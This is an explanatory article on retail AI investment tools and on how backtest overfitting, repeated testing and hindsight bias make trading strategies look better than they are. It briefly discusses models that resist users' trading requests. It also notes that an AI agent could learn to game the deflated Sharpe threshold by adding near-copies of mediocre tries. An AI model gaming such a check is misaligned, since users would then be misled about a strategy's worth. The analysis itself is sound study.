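# Should AI investment tools challenge a user's thesis or build what they are asked to build?

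## How an idea typed in plain English becomes a live trading strategy

AI investment tools turn an idea written in ordinary English into a portfolio or a set of trading rules, test it on past prices and, if the user approves, trade it with the user's money. Hedge funds have long done the same with programmers and data teams. Several American brokerages now offer this to anyone with an account, using a language model to do the programmers' work.

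The user types in a thesis, a belief about what will make money, such as the belief that semiconductor firms with high margins will beat the market. The thesis may be wrong, or it may be right but already reflected in share prices, or right but a poor choice for someone who needs the money next spring. The tool can build a strategy from it in any of these cases. Whether it should raise a doubt first is an open question for the firms that sell these tools, and the answer depends partly on what the tools do at each step.

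### Three designs

SoFi, a consumer-finance company, bought the start-up Composer and launched Composer by SoFi on 23 June 2026. The user describes a strategy, AI helps turn it into rules with weights, conditions and filters, and the rules run automatically once the user activates the strategy. SoFi (2026) contrasts this with "agentic" trading, in which a model keeps making decisions, and argues that fixed rules let investors see how their strategies work. That seems right, at least in that the user can read the rules beforehand and they stay the same in a panic as on a calm day.

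Users who don't want to write a strategy can search more than 2,000 from Composer's community. SoFi gives the example of an investor who feels they missed a rally in AI stocks, finds a strategy focused on AI and semiconductor leaders, checks how it would have performed and deploys it "within seconds". This investor seems especially likely to benefit from a tool that challenges their thesis. It is unclear how many such customers there are, because SoFi's announcement gives a membership figure for the whole company, 14.7 million, but none for Composer.

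In November 2025, the online brokerage Public launched Generated Assets, which turns a theme the user types into a custom index, a weighted list of stocks that the user can buy as a whole. A group of AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps) builds the index by screening thousands of companies against the theme. *Trim Banks If Fed Cuts Rates* (Chmiel, 2025) reported Public's claim that users had created more than 2,500 of these indexes in a month, and compared that with the fewer than 4,000 exchange-traded funds launched since the format began. The comparison makes the product look more impressive than it is, because typing a sentence is much easier than finding a sponsor and completing the paperwork for a fund. The count also doesn't show how many people created the indexes. Public also planned to accept conditional trading instructions from early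 2026, such as cutting bank stocks if the Federal Reserve lowers interest rates. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that by September Public's customers could connect their own AI agents.

Robinhood lets the AI do more of the trading. With Agentic Trading, which Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May, a customer connects an outside AI agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a dedicated brokerage account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models operate other software. The agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the dedicated one. Robinhood warns in its *Agentic Trading overview* that the agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask.

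Having to connect two pieces of software deterred many people, so in September Robinhood added an in-app version called Robinhood Agents. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) described it as "coming soon" to eligible US customers, with manual approval of each trade on by default. Roberts reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access from that week. Finder now lists the in-app version, options and crypto among the service's features; the May launch covered only shares.

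Robinhood's user numbers are the most informative of the three. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, over 100,000 by the second-quarter earnings call and over 150,000 by late September, but that is only about half of one per cent of its customers. The company also counts almost 30 million uses of its tools by agents each day. A tool use can be just a request for a share price, so this figure doesn't show how many trades agents make, although Roberts wrote that they were "transacting" that often. In July The Information found that customers were largely experimenting. Some pitted one agent against another, and some appeared to want the accounts mainly for research.

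### One request, stage by stage

One sample prompt on Public's *Generated Assets* page is "Semiconductor manufacturers with high gross margins and low P/E ratios." Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production. The P/E ratio is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. On Public, the user types the prompt into a box and waits. In Composer, the prompt would open a guided exchange in which the user picks parameters step by step. On Robinhood, the user would send it to the agent as a chat message.

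The prompt describes some companies but doesn't yet state the user's thesis that they will beat the market. A tool could ask for the thesis at this point, before the user has seen any charts that might make them fond of the idea.

The tool then translates the prompt into specific criteria, which takes more judgement than the user may notice. It has to turn "high" and "low" into numbers and decide whether "manufacturers" includes firms that design chips and pay others to make them. Some of the highest margins in the industry belong to designers, so that decision could change the portfolio more than anything else in the prompt. Public shows the user a list of companies, while Robinhood shows whatever plan the agent writes out. Composer shows a rule, perhaps to hold the ten chipmakers with the highest margins among those with a P/E below 20, and to refresh the list every quarter. The rule makes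 these choices clearest, because anyone can see the cutoff of 20 and dispute it. A tool can raise a modest objection at this stage by pointing out that the result depends on whether designers count, which the prompt leaves open.

The tool then runs a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past prices. Public does this automatically and compares the result with a benchmark, the S&P 500 index of about 500 large American companies. Composer also lets users test a strategy before they activate it.

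It is less clear whether Robinhood offers backtesting. Its launch announcement described a trader backtesting a mean-reversion strategy, which buys shares after an unusual fall in the hope that they recover. But *Trading with your agent*, an early Robinhood guide, lists ten functions, and none runs a backtest or supplies prices older than the previous close. An agent with only those functions would have had to find the data elsewhere and write the simulation itself. Robinhood has since added technical indicators and company earnings, The Information reported.

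### Reading a backtest

In an invented example, the user sees a backtest covering years 1 to 3, in which the portfolio and the index both start at $10,000.

| Year | Chip portfolio | Value | S&P 500 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50% | $15,000 | +20% | $12,000 |
| 2 | −10% | $13,500 | 0% | $12,000 |
| 3 | +20% | $16,200 | +10% | $13,200 |
| 4 | −10% | $14,580 | +10% | $14,520 |
| 5 | +5% | $15,309 | +10% | $15,972 |

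After three years, the portfolio is $3,000 ahead of its benchmark. Its drawdown, the fall from a peak to the low that follows, is 10%, from $15,000 to $13,500. A portfolio can fall much further between year-ends, so a serious backtest uses daily prices.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (what the money would earn in something like short-term government debt), divided by the volatility of returns, with both measured per year. Over years 1 to 3, the portfolio returned 20% on average, with a sample standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If the risk-free rate is 2%, its Sharpe ratio is (20 − 2) / 30 = 0.6. The index averaged 10% with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8. The portfolio made more money than the index but earned less for the risk it took. A chart of the two shows the extra money clearly, but the user has to judge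 the risk by eye.

Suppose the user chose the cut-off for "high" margins because it gave the best result over those three years. Years 1 to 3 are then in-sample, meaning that they helped to choose the strategy, so the good result in those years partly reflects how the cut-off was chosen. Years 4 and 5 are out-of-sample because they played no part in the choice. Over those two years, the portfolio loses 5.5% while the index gains 21%. This is a fairer test of the thesis, though two years of results is limited evidence.

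The example also compares the portfolio only with the S&P 500, a fault that no ratio will reveal. The thesis is about chip firms with high margins, and most companies in the index do not make chips. If every chipmaker rose by 50% in year 1, the margins had nothing to do with the portfolio's gain. A second line on the chart, for chipmakers in general, would show whether the margin filter improved returns.

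### From the chart to the order

Few users will stop at the first chart. Public lets them adjust weights or remove companies with follow-up prompts, and Composer lets them change their conditions and filters. Each revision is tested on the same historical data, and the user sees a line that climbs a little more steeply. The tool could report that this is the fourteenth version, or that removing the two worst performers from a list will improve almost any backtest.

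Once the user is satisfied, the strategy goes live. On Public, the user buys the index, and fractional shares spread even a small sum across every stock in it. In Composer, the rules start trading automatically and no model reviews the decision after that, so activation is the last natural point for an objection. Robinhood's design keeps a model involved in the trading, so the model could object whenever the facts change. Robinhood has also announced Loops, standing instructions that an agent repeats around the clock. Its early function list includes a function that simulates an order and returns alerts before the trade, which would be a natural place for a warning. But that function receives the order without the reasoning behind it, so it can't distinguish a purchase of chip shares based on a bad thesis from one based on a good thesis.

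### What a tool can question

Here, an objection means a specific statement that the thesis, or the evidence for it, has a fault. A general warning that investing is risky doesn't count, because it applies equally to every strategy. A tool may also question whether the strategy suits the user's finances, which is a separate matter from whether the thesis is true or the evidence for it is sound.

In the chip example, the user believes that high margins will last and that the market has underpriced them. A sceptic could reply that high margins attract competitors, or that a low P/E in a cyclical industry often means investors expect earnings to fall. This is an argument about economics, and the user may have better information about the industry than the tool has.

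A tool can criticize the user's evidence without disputing the thesis about chips, because a thesis can be true even if its backtest is worthless. The criticism here concerns the three-year window, the missing comparison with other chipmakers and the cut-off that the user chose after seeing the results.

An investment based on a sound thesis and good evidence may still be a poor fit for the user, for example if the money is next year's house deposit, or if the user is an engineer whose salary already depends on the chip industry. The products differ in how much of this they could detect. Robinhood's agent can read balances, positions and order history across the customer's Robinhood accounts, so it could notice that half the money there is already in chip shares. It won't have details of the user's rent or employer unless the user mentions them. Public presents Generated Assets as a screening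 tool that uses objective criteria, and its disclosures leave the user to judge fit.

### The dispute

Companies that sell these tools mostly describe them as a way to carry out instructions. Saini's *SoFi deepens AI-powered trading ambitions with Composer deal* quotes SoFi's chief executive, Anthony Noto, promising that anyone with an idea they can explain in plain English "can now build, test, and automate it". On its second-quarter earnings call, Robinhood (2026) listed models' resistance to requests among the sources of friction. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said "sometimes they'll fight you" and added that the company was working on it. (Robinhood has a financial interest in reducing friction, since it earns money from the firms that execute its customers' orders.) On this view, a tool that resists a lawful request is defective. The opposing view starts from the customer's likely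 results. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) says that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or underperform, and in Money (2026) Josip Rupena, who runs a mortgage lender, says people "basically want a money-printing machine". If these are the users, an assistant that can detect a flaw in an idea should mention it, even if the user didn't ask. Robinhood's own sample prompts include a request for the case for and against a stock, so users can already ask for criticism, and the disagreement is over whether to offer it to those who don't. Tenev's complaint doesn't quite settle which side Robinhood is on, because a company could fix a model's general reluctance to trade, which tells the user nothing about a particular investment, and still keep objections specific enough to be useful.

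## How testing many versions makes a worthless strategy look good

When a user revises a strategy and the backtest improves, the strategy may be better, or the user may just have gotten lucky on another try. The chart looks the same either way, but the number of revisions helps tell the two apart.

Data snooping is using the same data repeatedly to find a pattern and to confirm it. It leads to backtest overfitting, or choosing a strategy because it fits the accidents of past data, so its results don't carry over to new data.

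### How good the luckiest version looks

A strategy with no merit has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured Sharpe ratio will still differ from zero by chance. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) starts from the standard result that the standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over y years is about 1/√y. That is 1.0 for one year, 0.45 for five years and 0.32 for ten. Using daily instead of monthly prices barely reduces this error, because it depends mainly on how many years the data cover.

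One worthless strategy therefore has only about a 1.3% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 or more over five years. Someone who tries 45 of them and keeps the best has 45 such chances. For N independent tries, the Sharpe ratio of the best one will average about

(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 45 versions, the two z values are 2.01 and 2.40, and the bracket is 2.24. Dividing by √5 gives an average of 1.0 for the best version. For 2,000 versions, the bracket is 3.45 and the best version's average is about 1.5 over the same five years.

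The table applies the formula to other cases. Every strategy in it is worthless.

| Versions tried | 1 year of data | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 3.45 | 1.99 | 1.54 | 1.09 |

The first few versions tested account for most of the inflation in the best result. Going from 45 worthless versions to 2,000 raises the best result expected from luck by only about half. A short history inflates it more. The best of ten worthless versions tested on one year of data looks as good as the best of 2,000 tested on five years. This is a problem for the products on sale, since Composer runs its backtests over the most recent year unless the user changes the setting. Its guide says investors often view a Sharpe ratio above 3.0 with scepticism, but on one year of data the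 best of 45 worthless strategies would usually fall below that threshold.

These figures are averages, which a few very lucky winners pull up. With five years of data, the best of 45 worthless versions reaches a Sharpe ratio of 1 only about 44% of the time. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the odds when they write that someone who tries more than 45 versions is "almost guaranteed" to find one that does. Even so, 44% is much higher than the 1.3% chance for a single version.

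Shares usually earn more than the risk-free rate over long periods, so a portfolio of random shares can have a decent Sharpe ratio without any skill in choosing them. The same formula works for shares if the return above a benchmark replaces the return above the risk-free rate. In the chip example, the portfolio beat the index by 30 points in year 1, trailed it by 10 in year 2 and beat it by 10 in year 3. Its average lead was 10 points with a standard deviation of 20, which gives a ratio of 0.5. Over three years, the best of three worthless cut-offs would also have a ratio of about 0.5 on average. So if the user tried "high margins" at 40%, 50% and 60% and kept the winner, luck alone would produce roughly the same backtest result.

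Bailey and colleagues also generated about four years of random daily prices, which contain no pattern to exploit, and tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on them. The versions differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the size of loss that triggers a sale and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best version entered on the eleventh business day of the month and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard significance test, which doesn't account for the other 8,799 versions, gave a probability of less than 1% that the true ratio was below zero. A story about mid-month pay cheques could easily make this rule sound sensible.

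### Versions that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but the versions a user tries rarely are. A list of chipmakers with margins above 50% is nearly the same as a list of those with margins above 51%, so backtesting the second list adds almost no chance of a lucky result.

If the 8,800 rules in the random-price example had been independent, the best should have scored about 1.9 over four years. It scored 1.27, which is what one would expect from about 100 independent rules. The figure of 100 is rough because it comes from a single draw, but it makes sense for the number to be below 8,800, since buying on the eleventh and holding for four days overlaps heavily with holding for five.

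The tries in an AI search overlap even more. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had language models propose and revise strategies in a loop, and found that a hundred tries amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones. Over five years, the best of 100 independent worthless strategies would have an average Sharpe ratio of 1.13, and the best of seven about 0.6, so counting only independent tries nearly halves the standard a strategy has to meet. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent tries with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns underlie a set of related series. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026), which proposes a robustness grade for strategies, also bases its correction on the effective number of tries instead of the raw count.

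A tool can easily obtain the raw count, but using it would unfairly treat someone who nudged a cut-off thirty times as if they had tested thirty different ideas. Calculating the effective number requires the return series of each version, which a tool that ran the backtests would already have.

### Four ways to correct for the search

The simplest correction is the **minimum backtest length**, which rearranges the formula above. Its inputs are the number of independent tries and a Sharpe ratio S, and its output is the number of years of data at which the best worthless version would average S:

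minimum years ≈ (the bracket for N tries / S)², which is always less than 2 ln(N) / S²

With S at 1.0, seven tries need about two years of data, 45 need five, and 2,000 need about twelve. Anyone can apply this rule from a single line of text. However, it uses no information about the strategy itself, and Bailey and colleagues describe it as a necessary but not sufficient condition, because a backtest can be long enough and still be overfit. The rule is also easy to confuse with the minimum track record length, which applies to a single strategy and doesn't account for how many others someone tried, as *Equity Strategy Backtesting* points out.

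Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the winning strategy's own result. Their **deflated Sharpe ratio** takes in the winner's returns, the number of tries N, and the variance V of the Sharpe ratios across all the tries. The first step is to calculate the score that luck would produce, which is √V times the bracket. The second is to work out how far the winner exceeds it:

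deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR and the threshold are per period, not per year, T is the number of periods, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The terms under the square root in the denominator adjust for lopsided and extreme returns, which make a Sharpe ratio less reliable. The output is between 0 and 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

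*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026), which predates the study on search loops, shows this effect in AI-generated strategies. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 generated a hundred strategies for shares in large American companies, and the system recorded 102 tries. The best strategy bet against recent price moves using a momentum gauge and trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio from 2017 to 2021 was 1.69, compared with 0.98 for an S&P 500 fund. But the threshold after 102 tries was 1.21, and the gap of 0.48 is about 1.07 standard errors over five years, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and the fund's was 0.67.

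The deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold depends on how widely the tries' results vary, so adding a try close to the average can lower it. According to the derivation in Gençay's paper on search loops, one more average try lowers the threshold by about 0.4% when 100 are already on record. A user who keeps testing near-copies of a mediocre version would slowly make the best version look more credible, and an AI agent that had to pass the threshold could learn to do this deliberately. Gençay's remedies are to set a minimum for the variance in advance or never let the threshold fall.

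The measure also can't detect a backtest that uses future information. Gençay planted a strategy that knew the next day's return, and it received a perfect 1.00. (How future information gets into a backtest by accident is a separate subject, covered in the next section.)

Rejecting a good strategy may be the more serious error for someone with a sound thesis. Even without correcting for multiple tries, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data before its result is two standard errors above zero. Gençay repeated the AI search five times with a smaller budget, and all five winning strategies made money in the later period, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70. None came near 0.95. Holding all the shares scored 0.60 over the same years, so the five strategies were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. A low deflated Sharpe ratio isn't enough evidence for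 a tool to tell the user that a strategy is worthless.

Calculating the **probability of backtest overfitting** (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) requires the full return history of every version, including the discarded ones. Gençay's implementation cuts the history into 16 blocks and goes through all 12,870 ways of dividing them into two halves. Each time, it finds the best version in one half and checks how that version ranks in the other. The probability is the share of divisions in which that version ranks at or below the median. If the share is high, doing best in one period is weak evidence of doing well in the next.

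The measure worked well in a search across 39 exchange-traded funds, where the probability was 0.80 and the Sharpe ratio of the AI's chosen strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23. It failed for the strategy whose Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18, where the probability was only 0.01. Most of the other candidates in that search lost money, so the chosen strategy kept its rank even though its profits disappeared. The measure only compares versions with each other, so a low probability doesn't mean that the best version will make money.

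The oldest of the four is the **reality check**, which White (2000) proposed in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*. It tests the hypothesis that even the best version is no better than a benchmark, such as buying and holding an index. The test uses the performance of every version relative to that benchmark. A computer builds many alternative histories by joining random stretches of the real one, adjusts the results so that no version has a true advantage, and records the best version's lead each time. The p-value is the share of these histories in which luck alone produced a lead at least as large as the real one.

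This method accounts for overlap between versions automatically, because versions that moved together in the real history also move together in the artificial ones. However, nm.dev's *on whites 2000 reality check* (2011) explains that including poor and irrelevant strategies can make the test less likely to find a real advantage, and points to a modified version that Peter Hansen published in 2005 to fix this. The modified test is less conservative, but someone still has to supply every version.

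A user can keep back the last two years of data and test the winning strategy on them, but this works only once. If the result is disappointing and the user revises the strategy and tries again, the reserved years have helped to choose the strategy and are now in-sample. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, make the general point that a person who tries hard enough can find a strategy with no merit that does well on both sets of data. A user who reserves data therefore still needs to count the tries.

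### The missing count

All these methods therefore depend on a record of the search, and people rarely keep one. Bailey and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the number of tries "is almost never reported". Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, found slightly better reporting in a review of 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which contained a trading test. Only 9% of the 75 adjusted a result for multiple tries, and 23% either did that or disclosed how many candidates they had searched. Others reported how many times they reran one configuration with different random seeds, which is useful for other purposes but isn't the N in the formula.

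The median test period in those papers was 12 months. Only 13 of the papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. On one year of data, that is about what the best of 25 worthless strategies would average. This doesn't mean that the strategies were worthless, and the 13 papers may have used longer tests than the rest. (Zhang sells research tools in this area, but has released the coding of each paper so that others can check it.)

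Academics can report how many versions they tested in a methods section, but a retail user has nowhere to record that number and probably doesn't know that it matters. Software that runs the tests can record them automatically, as Gençay's system did by adding one database row per try. The record won't be complete, because the user may have tested ideas on another platform or read about a strategy that someone else chose from thousands, but it would still be much better than no record.

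### Composer's tutorial

Composer's help pages include a tutorial on building a strategy with ChatGPT. It is a useful example because the writer behaves as a typical user would.

The tutorial starts with a simple strategy based on TQQQ, a fund that aims for three times the daily return of the Nasdaq-100 index. The strategy beats the S&P 500 over longer periods, but with painful falls. The writer asks ChatGPT to add foreign funds, and the annual return comes out at 0.8%, perhaps worse than holding cash. The writer then asks for a rule that moves into volatility funds, which track expected market turbulence, when the Nasdaq has become too strong. That version returns 7.4% a year. Finally, the writer replaces the foreign fund with BITO, a bitcoin fund, and reports that annual returns "have more than doubled" from the first version.

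The writer gives no reason why bitcoin should go well with a leveraged Nasdaq fund. The writer adds it because the earlier versions disappointed, and stops revising because the new number is good. If this fourth version had also disappointed, the writer would presumably have tried a fifth.

Four versions isn't many. The best of four worthless strategies would average a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.5 over five years, which would excite few people. The larger problem is that the final backtest starts much later than the S&P 500 line on the same chart, because Composer can't test a strategy before all of its funds existed. If the original TQQQ version was tested over a longer period, the claim that the return "more than doubled" compares returns from different periods. The change in period could have doubled the return even if bitcoin had added nothing.

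According to the tutorial, the backtest starts late because BITO has been available only since mid-2022. The date is wrong, since ProShares (2021), the fund's manager, announced its launch for 19 October 2021. Perhaps the backtest does start in 2021 and the writer misremembered the date. Or perhaps another fund limited how far back it could go. According to Composer's guide to backtests, many strategies can't be tested before 2022 because they use the volatility funds UVIX and SVIX, which date from that year. The tutorial doesn't name its volatility funds.

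A backtest's start date affects its result. According to *ETF Launches* (2021), bitcoin reached a record high one day after BITO began trading. By mid-2022, bitcoin had lost more than half its value. A backtest that starts in mid-2022 leaves out that crash but includes the recovery.

Composer warns in its tutorial that "A short backtest period is often a red flag", and it suggests either investing real money or watching the strategy for a while without investing. Watching first is good advice, and the platform makes it easy. But a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of 1.0, so a year of watching would identify a disastrous strategy but little else.

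Composer's own *How to Avoid Overfit Investment Strategies* describes data snooping as "testing multiple strategies and picking the best one" and warns that investors get hooked on tweaking their results. It advises users to begin with a reason why the strategy should work, and to check nearby settings. If a rule that sells after a 7% fall does much better than rules that sell after 5% or 10%, the difference is probably noise. If the tutorial's writer had followed this advice, they would not have made the bitcoin swap, or would at least have explained it. The advice is on a different page from the button that produces a new version, which seems like a strong argument for putting the objection where the user is working.

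### Choosing from a library

Multiple testing is a concern even for someone who picks a ready-made strategy from a library and runs only one backtest, or none, because the people who built the library have already tested many strategies.

SoFi's launch announcement described more than 2,000 community strategies, and Composer's *What is Trade with AI?* puts the number at over 3,000. Composer's AI "surfaces top-performing" strategies and explains how they work. If all 2,000 were worthless and independent, the best would still have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 over five years, or 3.45 over one year, Composer's default. With 3,000, the five-year figure rises only to about 1.6.

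The strategies aren't independent. Many hold the same popular leveraged funds, so the effective number could be far below 2,000. But each strategy is also already the best of its author's own revisions. If every author tried 20 versions and published the best, the library is a selection from 40,000 tries, and the best of 40,000 independent ones would average about 1.9. Nobody outside Composer can tell which effect is larger. The totals on an older version of Composer's home page, more than 5 million backtests and about 900,000 executed orders, hint at how much authors revise. That is five or six backtests per order, and a single live strategy can place hundreds of orders, so the number of backtests per live strategy must be much higher.

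White recognized that the reality check can account for other people's data snooping only if it also includes their records of what they tested. A user who finds a strategy in a library doesn't have those records, but the company that hosts the library may have most of them.

Composer marks an out-of-sample start date for its strategies, and its guide lists strong results before that date followed by weaker ones afterwards as a sign of overfitting. This helps protect a user who already has one strategy in mind. It helps less if the user, or the AI, sorts the whole library by results since that date, because those results are then used to choose the strategy, and the luckiest of 2,000 strategies comes out on top again. White compares this kind of selection to an old newsletter scam. The sender tells half the recipients that the market will rise and half that it will fall, then writes again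 only to those who received the right prediction. After several months of this, the remaining recipients have seen only correct forecasts. The top strategy in a library can owe its record to the same kind of selection, even if no one has been dishonest.

### What happened after people chose

A trading rule chosen because it did best on random data should have no advantage on new data. Bailey, Ger and colleagues built an online simulator that finds the best monthly trading rule on random, artificial prices and then tries it on new ones. Over 400 runs, the winning rules' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 for the original prices and zero for the new ones. Real strategies might do better, since some contain a sound idea, but they might also do worse. In other simulations, Bailey and colleagues found that if unusual gains tend to reverse later, the best-looking versions go on to lose money.

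The closest real-world comparison to today's AI tools is Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices. In 2016, Thomas Wiecki and three co-authors compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their later results. Differences in backtest Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later ones (R² < 0.025), according to their abstract, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*.

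The later period was too short for this result to prove that backtests are useless, though people often cite it as proof. LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* gives the period as June 2015 to February 2016, during a single bull market. A Sharpe ratio measured over about 0.7 years has a standard error of around 1.2, so even perfect backtests would have predicted it badly. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, and each algorithm had one honest five-year backtest with no revisions, the expected R² would be about 2%, close to the real one. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be about 8%, and overfitting would be a better explanation for the shortfall. The R² alone isn't enough to tell which of these was the case.

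A more informative result from the study is that algorithms whose developers had done more backtesting showed a larger gap between their backtest and later Sharpe ratios. This pattern would be expected from overfitting, and noise in the later period wouldn't produce it by itself. The result isn't conclusive. LeCompte notes that the study measured backtesting by the total number of days simulated, which doesn't distinguish people who tested many versions from people who tested a few versions on long histories. People may also have tested weak ideas more, since strong ones need less tinkering. Still, of the findings here, this one best supports a tool that counts revisions and mentions the count.

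The study also found that backtests predicted risk quite well, with an R² of 0.67 for volatility and 0.34 for maximum drawdown. A user can reasonably rely on a backtest to estimate a strategy's risk while doubting the returns it shows. The relationship between backtest and later Sharpe ratios was close to zero and slightly positive, so there was little sign, at least in those months, that overfit strategies reversed and went on to lose money.

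Professionals have had the same trouble over longer periods. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarizes a 2017 paper by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez on 215 strategies that 17 investment banks developed and promoted. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live results 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% in live trading. Only 18 of the 215 strategies matched or beat their backtest, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio.

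Some of that fall may have other causes, such as too many investors copying the same idea or a few bad years for popular styles of investing. But the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. More conditions and parameters mean more versions to choose from, so this gap fits overfitting better than bad luck in the market. A bank also has an incentive to promote the strategies with the best backtests and drop the rest, which is the same selection a user makes when keeping version fourteen.

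The evidence on AI-generated strategies is newer and comes mostly from one researcher. Besides the gpt-4.1 search, Gençay ran the same procedure with Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, which explored more varied ideas. Its best strategy had a modest Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the backtest and −0.33 afterwards. An AI system can test a hundred versions before its user sees a single chart, so someone who asked for one strategy and received one may not know that any selection took place.

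In the November follow-up, Gençay made the correction part of the search. The system raised or lowered its threshold as the tries accumulated, and it could finish by reporting that it had found nothing it could certify. It did so in 36 of 37 searches. Another 16 searches ran without the correction, and all of them presented a strategy. Strategies from both groups did about equally well on later data, with neither group's results distinguishable from zero. So the correction didn't help the AI find better strategies, but it greatly changed what a user would have been told. When a rule stopped the search once further tries seemed unlikely to help, the system reached the same conclusion after eight or nine tries instead of a hundred.

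## How hindsight enters the choice of stocks and the language model

Look-ahead bias can make even a single backtest misleading, so counting the user's tries won't reveal it. It occurs when a backtest uses information that was not available at the simulated date. AI investment tools can introduce it by choosing companies today and then simulating their past, or by relying on a language model trained on data from after the simulated date.

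### Today's companies, yesterday's prices

Public's Generated Assets builds a list of stocks and then backtests it over up to ten years, according to FA Magazine's *This Tool Lets You Create An Investment Index In Seconds* (2025). Customers have to be able to buy every stock on the list, so it can't include a company that went bankrupt halfway through those ten years. Leaving out firms that have since disappeared creates survivorship bias, a kind of look-ahead bias.

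In an invented example, an investor puts $1,000 into each of ten equal-sized firms in the same theme. Five years later, three of the firms have failed and their shares are worthless. The other seven holdings are worth $5,000, $3,500, $2,000, $1,500, $1,000, $600 and $400, or $14,000 altogether. Over the same five years, an index fund gains 60%, or 9.9% a year.

| Firms in the backtest | Start | End | Total return | Per year |
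|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | $10,000 | $14,000 | +40% | 7.0% |
| The seven survivors | $7,000 | $14,000 | +100% | 14.9% |
| The three largest today | $3,000 | $10,500 | +250% | 28.5% |

Someone who bought the whole theme five years ago did worse than the index. A tool that looks for the theme's companies today finds only seven, and its backtest beats the index by five percentage points a year. If the user asks for the theme's "leaders", the tool will probably choose the three largest, which are the largest because they grew the most. In this example, choosing the leaders inflates the return more than leaving out the failures does.

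One of Public's sample prompts asks for "Top-performing space stocks" with little debt. A backtest of these stocks will show that they performed well because they were chosen for their past performance. The prompt for chipmakers with high margins and low P/E ratios is less affected by hindsight. Firms with high margins today probably include many whose profits and share prices have risen, but the limit on P/E should exclude some of the biggest winners.

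A longer backtest reduces the effect of luck but not of hindsight. If firms in the invented theme keep failing at the same rate, the survivors' annual return will be about eight percentage points too high over ten years, just as it is over five. The margin of error shrinks, so the inflated return looks more certain. Hindsight also makes backtests a worse guide to risk, which they predicted fairly well for Quantopian's algorithms, because the missing firms are the ones that lost everything.

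The size of this bias will vary a lot between themes. Many young biotech firms disappear over an ordinary five-year period, but few large banks do. Some companies disappear because someone buys them, often at a premium, and leaving those out makes a theme look worse than it was. But the themes that excite users today are likely to be ones whose survivors did well.

### Theme funds after their launch

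The record of theme funds suggests that a theme portfolio could earn less than an average return after the user buys it. Hindsight alone would inflate the backtest but should leave later returns roughly average. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2023) found that specialized exchange-traded funds lost about 30% over their first five years after adjusting for risk, or 6% to 7% a year. High fees don't explain the loss, which the paper attributes to the funds' stocks being overvalued at launch. An earlier version reported that these stocks had high past returns and a lot of media exposure, and that the funds performed poorly as the hype faded.

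This evidence seems relevant to Generated Assets because Public's co-chief executive, Jannick Malling, presents the product as the next step after theme funds. In InvestmentNews' *Tiger-backed Robinhood rival riffs on direct indexing for DIY investors* (2025), he describes a trend from S&P 500 funds to ever narrower ones and says, "I think it ends with 100% personalization".

Users could do better than the buyers of those funds. A fund sponsor needs a theme that will sell, whereas a user can type in an unfashionable one or ask for cheap stocks. A user can also act within minutes of having an idea, while a sponsor has to launch a fund first, and the stocks may already be expensive by then. These advantages won't help someone who asks for AI leaders after a year of headlines about AI. A tool could check for this by comparing the stocks' valuations and recent returns with those of the wider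 market.

### The stocks that language models choose

Language models seem to prefer the same kind of stock. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected stock recommendations from several models every day and found that media attention was the main driver of the recommendations. One version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money into Nvidia, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026).

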